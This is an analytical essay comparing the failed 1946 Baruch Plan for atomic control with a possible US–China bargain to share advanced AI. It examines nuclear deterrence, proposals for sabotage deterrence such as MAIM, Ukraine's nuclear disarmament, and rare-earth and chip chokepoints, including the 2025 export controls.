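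The consultants had wanted to leave the timetable to negotiation, but according to Wu, Acheson's committee insisted on a section about stages. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb at once would leave Moscow stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, but they gave in because somebody else would otherwise have written the section.

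A section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) puts control of raw materials first and leaves the handover of American plants and bombs to later stages. It reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have the advantage in atomic weapons. Acheson's covering letter added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the new agency began work.

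### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also added penalties for violators, calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" in his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in full in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters.

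Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when "an adequate system for control" was in effective operation and punishments were in place. The promise was also "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so Congress could still refuse. Baruch named no date and no outside party to judge whether the system was adequate.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. His proposal, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing bombs within three months. Committees would then study how to exchange scientific information and ensure that states complied.

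| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | An international agency surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | The agency surveys uranium and thorium and brings them under its control | States sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| End of American bomb-making | At some later stage, with no date | After controls and punishments are working | As soon as the ban takes effect |
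| Existing American bombs | Given up during the transition, with the method left vague | Disposed of under the treaty, after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Answer to a violation | Other states get a warning and time to react | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws, with any Security Council action open to a veto |

Baruch fought hardest to remove the veto, though it was probably the issue that mattered least. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war despite its veto in the Security Council. Removing the veto could not have made anyone willing to fight. The Council was also one of the few places where the Soviet Union could block a majority that usually sided with the United States.

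### Why the order of steps mattered

The American plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and admit foreign inspectors at the start. The United States would keep its bombs until the end, and would have a large say in deciding when that stage had been reached. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that Moscow had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. In his view, Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could abandon the process partway through and lose little.

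Secrecy also protected the Soviet programme from attack. During the monopoly years several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. War planners struggled to choose targets because they knew little about Soviet sites, and the first stage of the American plan would have given them much of that information.

A survey of Soviet mines and plants could defeat a bargain that both sides want, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose full international control is worth 6 to each side. Without it, the monopoly is worth 5 to Washington and building a bomb in secret is worth 4 to Moscow, so both prefer control. But after the survey, Washington knows how long its monopoly will last and which sites to target. The monopoly is now worth 8 to Washington, and the exposed programme is worth only 1 to Moscow. Washington would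 then do better to walk away, and if Moscow expects this, it will refuse the survey.

Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk to the United States. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, the Soviet Union would still have its large armies and could continue a secret programme while the committees discussed inspection.

Smaller, alternating steps might have helped. Suppose Moscow opened a quarter of its sites at a time, and Washington gave up a quarter of its atomic strength after each. The first survey would raise the value of the monopoly only from 5 to 5.75, which is still less than 6, so Washington would continue. It would keep doing so as long as each quarter it gave up lowered the monopoly's value by more than the next survey raised it. Moscow would never have more than a quarter of its secrets exposed without a matching American step.

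Atomic strength was hard to divide this way. Destroying a few bombs would have made little difference while the plants that made them kept running. An early uranium survey might also have revealed most of the important facts about the Soviet programme at once.

The simplest early American step would have been to stop making bombs during the talks. Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, considered this in a classified memorandum of October 1946 (Wellerstein 2012, *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture"*). Tolman thought a halt wouldn't satisfy the Soviets, who could argue that production was continuing in secret or that the United States already had a large stockpile. He also warned that resuming production later would damage international relations.

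The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and according to Wellerstein it kept none of them assembled. Officials didn't want Moscow to know how few there were. This secrecy made the monopoly look stronger, but it meant they couldn't show that a halt would leave the arsenal small, which made it harder to offer a believable concession.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), which followed the main proposals Baruch had made for the United States. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the Commission's approval was not enough to adopt it. The Commission wrote two more reports and suspended its talks in November 1949.

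The Soviet position shifted slightly in those years. Moscow came to accept periodic inspections of plants that governments had declared, but it refused to have inspectors permanently on its territory and largely ignored the problem of hidden sites. The majority replied that a ban could not protect honest states without a full system of control. The majority's critics complained that the American plan "postponed everything essential", according to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

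The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American planners. One war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves had doubted that the Soviet Union had enough good uranium or the skill to use poor ore. American officials overrated their lead by several years, and a leader that overrates its lead sees less need to offer the laggard a better bargain.

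### Explanations for the failure

Historians of the American side emphasize politics in Washington. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon*, describes Baruch as a hawkish negotiator who refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The State Department had less control over him than it wanted. Wu reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had pledged in writing to disclose nothing without safeguards and to make no agreement without Congress's consent. Barton Bernstein adds that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on keeping the domestic programme under civilian control than on examining the international plan. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch may have designed his proposal as propaganda.

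Better politics would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to bargain, and there is strong evidence that he wasn't. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko find that Stalin had little fear of an arms race and expected to catch up.

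The papers also suggest that Soviet concessions were mostly tactical. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose inspection altogether. Within weeks Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed adding international control to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed. If only fear of being cheated had held the Soviet government back, Stalin might have looked for a safer order of steps, but the cables do not show him doing so.

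Many Americans believed that a single "atomic secret" protected them, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public. News of Soviet espionage made sharing anything harder to defend, though historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Katherine Sibley thinks the espionage undermined trust, while Herken sees less effect. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Stalin, who regarded foreign inspectors as a threat, would have accepted any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington.

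The commitment problem could have stopped a deal even between governments that wanted one. Craig and Radchenko stress how hard it was to design a transition that kept both sides safe when only one of them had the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added: "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." If Gromyko was right, Stalin's determination and his distrust of the American promise reinforced each other, and historians can't tell from the record what he would have done if he had believed the promise.

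Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes could each have made the plan fail on its own, and they doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. The British case helps to separate the causes, because Stalin played no part in it. Britain was a friendly democracy that had already done what it promised, and Washington still stopped sharing once the war was over and the promise had become inconvenient. Even a more trusting Soviet leader would therefore have had good reason to worry about the last stage of Baruch's plan.

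Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. A proposal to hand the world's most powerful weapon to an international agency became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from people who cared mainly about national power. They warn that such support can fade quickly. By mid-1946, they write, the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

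### How AI differs

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and most of the secrets, but private companies now develop most advanced AI. A president who promised China a share would be promising something that largely belongs to those companies, and Congress would probably have to pass laws to deliver it. As the McMahon Act showed, Congress could also make delivery illegal.

The American lead in AI models is also much shorter. The UN's atomic talks ran for more than three years, roughly six times as long as the American lead if that lead is about seven months. A lead that short leaves little time for a transfer in stages. Baruch's plan required a treaty, a new international agency and a survey of the world's uranium before the United States gave up anything. With AI, the balance of power could change several times before a comparable first stage was finished.

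Software is also harder to hand over gradually. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures would save a capable rival at most about a year on a five-year bomb programme, since the rival would still have to build the plants. A copy of a model's weights is the finished system, and the recipient needs only enough computing power to run it. One transfer could therefore give away most of what the leader has, and the leader could not take it back.

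Giving something up is also harder to prove in AI. An inspector can watch a state dismantle a bomb, but a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Data centres and chips are more like the plants that made the material for American bombs, because they are large, expensive and hard to copy. If the leader and the laggard tried to exchange small concessions, as Washington and Moscow never did, they could count chips more easily than models.

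The party that is behind is also in a different position today. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to respond if the United States broke its promises, whereas China already has a nuclear arsenal.

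## Nuclear weapons and sabotage as the laggard's leverage

A laggard with nuclear weapons could halt its AI programme and still be able to destroy some of the leader's cities. How much that protects its promised share depends on whether its second-strike capability would survive the leader's growing technical advantage, and whether the leader would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons if it withheld the share.

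### What a disarming strike requires

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how a state could escape nuclear retaliation in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. It could destroy all of its enemy's weapons in one surprise attack, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired. None of these is likely to be enough alone, so an attacker would probably have to attempt all of them within minutes or hours.

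| Task | Why it is hard | How advanced AI might help | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every missile submarine | Submarines are quiet, stay submerged for months, and can carry up to 200 warheads each | Combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor | Use decoys and jamming, and patrol close to home |
| Find every mobile launcher | The trucks move in short bursts and hide in tunnels or under bridges | Search satellite images far faster than human analysts | Build dummies, cover roads with netting, drive faster |
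| Silence the command system | Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and the American system has more than 150 parts | Find weaknesses in software | Keep separate networks and standing orders to retaliate |
| Intercept the remaining missiles | The attacker has less than 30 minutes and must tell warheads from decoys | Improve tracking and make interceptors cheaper | Build more missiles and decoys, or use other means of delivery |

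Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

The attacker needs near-certainty because failure costs so much. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. If the strike costs *I* to launch, succeeds with probability π and brings damage *D* when it fails, the prize must be worth at least

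(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000. At a 99 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth about 11 to justify a strike, and at 90 per cent, about 112. If the strike depends on four independent tasks, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is only 81 per cent and the prize must be worth about 229. The tasks overlap somewhat, since good missile defences could make up for a missed launcher. But nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so the attacker would be guessing at π.

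Fearon makes the same point about testing in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He also argues that each improvement in attack would lead the defender to hide, multiply or diversify its weapons, and that a state could do much of this without advanced AI. Winter-Levy also expects defenders to respond this way, but warns that launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and that letting junior officers launch without orders raises the risk of an unauthorised war.

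Strategists disagree about how much damage a leader would accept. Most academics think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of China's nuclear weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long rested on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view seriously might attack with lower odds of success than the academics expect.

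### How a long lead could weaken the second strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could weaken the laggard's nuclear deterrent, because cost has protected the ability to retaliate more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence costs ten times as much as attack. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the leader's costs for military hardware tenfold while the laggard's stayed the same. The leader could then afford satellites that watch for submarines and launchers everywhere, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

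His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. In his example the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000; a tenfold drop would only match the cost of the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and overheads make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI eliminated all of that, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the drop would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. But a leader whose economy had grown a hundredfold could spend more on each interceptor than its rival spends on each missile and still build enough of them, so the price ratio may matter less than he supposes.

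The time needed to replace weapons could hurt the laggard more than their price. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI sped up weapons research, a rival could find weaknesses in such a system before its successor was ready. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise if AI advances faster than states adapt. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, partly because Moscow was slow to respond. A laggard would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors, but it might not notice if the leader became much better at analysing data it already collected.

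Another essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that nuclear weapons give a lagging state time, but that this helps only if the state has AI of its own. It predicts that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, because China could use its AI industry to keep renewing its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that Russia's position will decay until it is vulnerable to political collapse.

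Under a guarantee, China would give up the advanced AI work that separates it from Russia in this argument. If it stopped all such work, its second strike would probably remain safe for some years and then become harder to maintain, just as the large payments fell due. The laggard would keep more of its leverage if the bargain let it use AI to protect its nuclear forces or supplied it with defensive tools. Pimpale doubts that the leader would accept treaty limits on its own satellites or interceptors, because only the laggard would gain from them.

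The leader might, however, gain from leaving the laggard confident in its second strike. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with that confidence are less likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A leader that undermined the laggard's confidence could therefore face an arsenal on hair-trigger alert, even if it never planned to attack.

### Threatening the AI programme itself

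In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on nuclear weapons, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They argue that a great power won't let a rival build superintelligence, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. It will threaten to disable the rival's AI projects first, beginning with mild disruption and escalating if the rival continues. The threat is somewhat credible because the largest data centres are hard to hide and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this standoff to arise anyway, and they want governments to make it safer by discussing limits in advance and letting each other check compliance.

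In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would respond with sabotage that delayed American work by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. Even a one-in-four chance of a long delay could persuade a leader to offer terms.

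Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal for the research organisation RAND. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since restated their objections:

- Neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe.
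- AI improves by small steps, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.
- A rival that reached superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent it.
- Two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough might attack over a misunderstanding.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also stresses the lack of a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses mainly on hidden projects and warns that a government might miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project.

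In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM. They propose drawing a red line at AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, and they expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, long enough to respond. They add that vague limits can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with one. In response to the charge that MAIM makes war more likely, they argue that racing to superintelligence already does, and that agreed steps of escalation would make the danger easier to manage.

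The reply about vague limits is persuasive for large, visible moves but less so for secret ones, because a government can't punish a breach it hasn't noticed. It may be fair to blame the race for the danger, but that doesn't answer the objection that the threat is weak.

A working threat of sabotage would help the laggard mainly before it signs, by giving the leader a reason to negotiate and protecting the laggard while the gap widens. The threat loses value as the leader's systems improve, and Pimpale expects sabotage to work only if it comes early, before sufficiently capable systems exist. Measures that some critics prefer would weaken the threat further. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that nobody is tempted to attack it. Mazarr recommends similar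 steps, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. These measures could make the race safer, but the laggard would lose a means of enforcing its promised share unless the leader deliberately left some of its data centres exposed.

### Defending survival and collecting a debt

A laggard whose second strike survives can still have leverage over a stronger rival. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is much weaker. That is why the United States hasn't been able to force North Korea to give up its weapons, even though, as Winter-Levy notes, the United States and South Korea together have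 about a thousand times North Korea's economic output.

North Korea also shows how little a state can extract from others with this power. Its nuclear weapons help protect the Kim family's rule by deterring an invasion, but the country has been under United Nations sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has not been able to compel its richer enemies to trade with it.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the laggard would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war and 8,000 if the leader conquered it. It would then accept up to an 80 per cent risk of war to prevent conquest. Now suppose the leader owes it 10 a year and stops paying for good. If the laggard values each year's payment at 95 per cent of the previous year's, it loses 200 in today's value, so it would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of war to get the payments back. That limit would be lower if the leader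 might not give in.

This threat is weak but not empty. If the payment makes up half of the laggard's income and a thousandth of the leader's, the laggard cares about it much more, and in Fearon's auction the side that cares more has the advantage. The leader might decide that so small a sum isn't worth even a slight risk of losing cities. Stopping a large payment all at once could therefore provoke a crisis the leader would rather avoid.

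The leader can avoid the crisis by cutting the payment gradually. Suppose any serious confrontation carries at least a 0.5 per cent risk of war, which gives the laggard an expected loss of at least 50. If the leader stopped the whole payment, the laggard would lose 200, so it would confront the leader. But if the leader cuts the annual payment by 0.5 each year, the laggard loses only 10 from each cut, too little to justify a confrontation over that cut alone. After twenty cuts, the laggard receives nothing.

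The laggard can foresee that it would lose about 128 in present value over the whole series of cuts, so it should confront the leader over the first one if doing so would stop the rest. But after the crisis, the leader could make another small cut, and the laggard would have to risk war again. The leader could also make cuts without announcing them, by delivering late or citing safety as a reason to restrict access.

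*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a similar strategy, in which a leader with a large technical lead builds up pressure and demands one concession at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war. The essay also points out that the leader can't tell in advance which demand will go too far. A government may put up with a lot and then react violently to something minor. This uncertainty probably discourages big cuts more than small ones, so it might protect most of a payment for some years.

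Limited sabotage would be a more proportionate response to a missed payment. To make cutting payments unprofitable, the laggard only has to do slightly more damage than the leader saves, which is far easier to threaten believably than nuclear war. But the leader could retaliate, and its defences would keep improving. The laggard could also arrange to receive things it can't live without, such as the systems that run its power grid, so that withholding them would come closer to an attack on its survival. This would make its threat easier to believe, but the laggard would depend much more heavily on the leader.

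Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let the leader get its way while losing almost nothing. A few surviving warheads may be enough to deny the leader an overwhelming advantage. The leader would then have a reason to leave the laggard's government in place, but it could do that and still stop handing over the promised share.

### What Ukraine gave up

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for assurances, which is more than an AI guarantee would require. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and in Budapest on 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it.

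The promises to Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum were weak even on paper. The English text calls them "security assurances" because American officials wanted to avoid the word "guarantees", which suggested a duty to fight. The signatories had to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if an attack involved nuclear weapons. In other cases they had to consult. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in March of that year Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing binding. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

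Analysts disagree about how much leverage Ukraine gave up, because it had the weapons but couldn't launch them while Moscow kept the codes and the command network. Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and the intercontinental missiles were designed to hit the United States, not a neighbour. Trying to take control also risked isolation, sanctions and perhaps a Russian attack while the country was nearly bankrupt. However, Ukraine had built some of the missiles itself and had many skilled engineers, and some analysts thought it could have gained control within a year or two. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons, because it couldn't defend itself against Russia without them and no other country would give it a meaningful guarantee.

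If the sceptics are right, Ukraine gave up an expensive option that it might never have been able to use. Either way, it was able to bargain with the weapons while they were on its territory. Under an agreement signed in January 1994, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads within ten months while Russia supplied 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in fuel for Ukrainian power stations over the same period, and both sides did so. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996, but the assurances about its borders had to hold for decades afterwards. Western governments sent weapons and money after the 2022 invasion, but the memorandum hadn't obliged them to.

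## Supplies the leader cannot do without

Nuclear retaliation is too destructive a response to a small cut in a payment, so a laggard also needs a milder threat, such as withholding goods. A government can delay a few export licences if the leader pays late, and stop every shipment if the leader stops paying. For this to hurt, the leader must need a product that it can't make or buy elsewhere.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why such products exist. Large suppliers have lower costs, and customers gain by using the same networks as everyone else, so much of the world's trade and finance ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. In 2012, for example, the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks from its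 messaging network, which banks use to arrange international transfers. A good with many independent suppliers offers no chokepoint, and even where one exists, the state needs laws and officials that can make companies obey.

### Who holds what

AI depends on production hubs in several countries. *Lithography* machines print circuits onto silicon, and factories called fabs turn the silicon into chips. Each AI processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Data centres, robots, electric cars and weapons use strong magnets made with *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94 per cent of the magnets. The agency's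 *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* gives the more recent refining figures in the table.

| Input | Who makes it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier | ASML took about two decades to bring them into mass production |
| Advanced AI chips | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024 |
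| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, an American company | Micron has the know-how but makes much of its memory in Asia |
| Refined rare earths | China, 85 per cent in 2025 | China would still have about 70 per cent in 2035 if planned projects elsewhere open on time |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, 94 per cent in 2024 | Existing plants elsewhere, with planned expansions, would meet less than a fifth of demand outside China in 2035 |

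China also leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, machine tools and electricity generation, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum essay criticising a proposed US–China agreement on AI. Most of these goods have other producers, so withholding them would delay the leader rather than stop it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. North American buyers already wait more than two years on average for the large transformers that connect such sites to the grid, and many critical transformer parts come from China.

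### The rare-earth controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, while Washington was raising tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 per cent, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued few licences. In May China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Trivium China's *Export controls drive China's REE magnet exports to five-year low* (2025). The United States received 46 tonnes, which Adamas Intelligence puts at 93 per cent below the previous year's monthly average.

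Factories ran short within about two months. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and its chief executive said in June that supply was "hand-to-mouth right now" (Fortune, 2025). Suzuki stopped making some models, and another Fortune report (2025) quoted the German car industry's warning of possible production losses. After talks in London that June, Beijing said it had issued a "certain number" of licences, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025). Exports recovered over the summer, then fell again in September. Reuters' *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears* (2025) described growing worry that China would use the same tactic again.

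At the end of September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls of its own. They covered five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, and products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or Chinese methods. The last rule shows the full chokepoint effect, because it applied even to companies that bought nothing directly from China. The IEA estimated that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The estimate counts the whole value of cars and other goods that manufacturers might be unable to finish, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

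Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea three weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms:

- China would suspend the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, issue general licences for American users of rare earths and several other minerals, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.
- The United States would take 10 percentage points off its tariffs, hold off higher ones for a year, and suspend for a year both the wider blacklist and its measures against Chinese shipping.

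It is hard to say how much of this was due to the rare-earth controls. American importers and farmers also wanted relief from the tariff war, and China made concessions of its own. The truce left the American ban on the most advanced AI chips in place, but Washington suspended a restriction it had introduced only weeks before. A rival without a chokepoint would probably not have achieved that so quickly.

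Neither side gave up its export controls. The White House described the general licences as "the de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023, yet the April licensing rules were still in force in December 2026, according to the newsletter Global Rift (*China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, a day before the October controls would have taken effect again, China extended the suspension of those controls by only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It later extended a separate pause on curbs affecting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness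 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The truce is a small example of a bargain that holds without a court to enforce it. Each government keeps its word because the other could resume its controls within days. Neither has had to trust the other for more than a year at a time, whereas a guarantee of future shares would need to last much longer.

### The same tool in American hands

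The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Because Dutch and Taiwanese companies use American technology in their factories and machines, Washington also has some legal authority over what they sell. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that, under a November 2026 rule, exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

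China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 to escape this dependence, and added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, compared with 1 to 4 per cent in 2025. This ratio can fall while Chinese output grows, because American output is growing faster. A chokepoint in chipmaking has therefore held for over a decade despite China's wealth and determination.

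If a laggard stopped selling magnets over a missed payment, the leader could retaliate by cutting off its supply of foreign chips and any AI services it had come to rely on. In 2025 each side could hurt the other, and they settled. But a laggard that had already closed its own AI programme might depend on the leader more than the leader depended on it.

### How long replacement takes

Money isn't the main obstacle to replacing Chinese magnets. The IEA estimates that supplying the rest of the world's needs would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than a tenth of the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Manufacturers could also absorb higher prices, because tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car.

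The delay in building new plants is harder to overcome. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a shortage of specialised machines and of people who know how to run them. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key process in making high-performance magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. New plants then need more time to reach the quality that high-tech customers demand. A stockpile can cover part of the wait. Holding a year's worth of the at-risk imports would cost countries outside China about $200 million a year, but China could slow stockpiling by limiting sales to what buyers currently use.

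Using a chokepoint also gives its victims a reason to depend on it less. Farrell and Newman expected this in 2019, and thought the American decision to cut off the Chinese firm ZTE had pushed Beijing towards making its own chips. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's rare-earth use by 30 per cent. But China kept the chokepoint, and its share of magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to far more by 2024. Buyers seem to have gone back to the cheapest supplier once the pressure eased.

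The reaction to the 2025 controls may be stronger. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals that year, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA. Much of that money has yet to reach projects, and total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent. China's share of refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, but companies must have planned most of the new plants before the April controls. Using a chokepoint often will probably shorten its life, though by years rather than months at today's pace.

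### What advanced AI would change

Much of the delay comes from acquiring know-how, which capable AI could supply. Suppose replacing Chinese magnets takes ten years, half spent learning the processes and obtaining the machines, and half on permits, construction and testing. If AI made the first half ten times faster and robots halved the second, the job would take three years. These numbers are only illustrative, but construction and permits would probably become the main delay once AI supplied the know-how. A new magnet that worked as well without rare earths would shorten the wait much more.

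For a while, though, the leader might need China more. Robots use magnets to control their movements, and the IEA expects automation and robotics to drive a growing share of demand after 2030. A leader that wanted to build many robots would need far more magnets just when it was trying to stop buying Chinese ones. It might also need Chinese robots and machine tools to build the new factories. The laggard's leverage could grow during the first years of an AI boom, then fall quickly once the leader's machines could make their own replacements.

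### Who would act for a laggard

China holds only the rare-earth chokepoints in the table. The others belong mainly to countries that depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, so it is unlikely to cut off American chip buyers to help China get its promised share. South Korea and the Netherlands are treaty allies of the United States. Pax Silica, a Trump administration initiative, is meant to bind partners like these into a shared AI supply chain. China could threaten to blockade Taiwan, which would deprive both China and the United States of Taiwanese chips, but this would carry the same risk of war that makes nuclear threats so hard to use over a broken promise to share.

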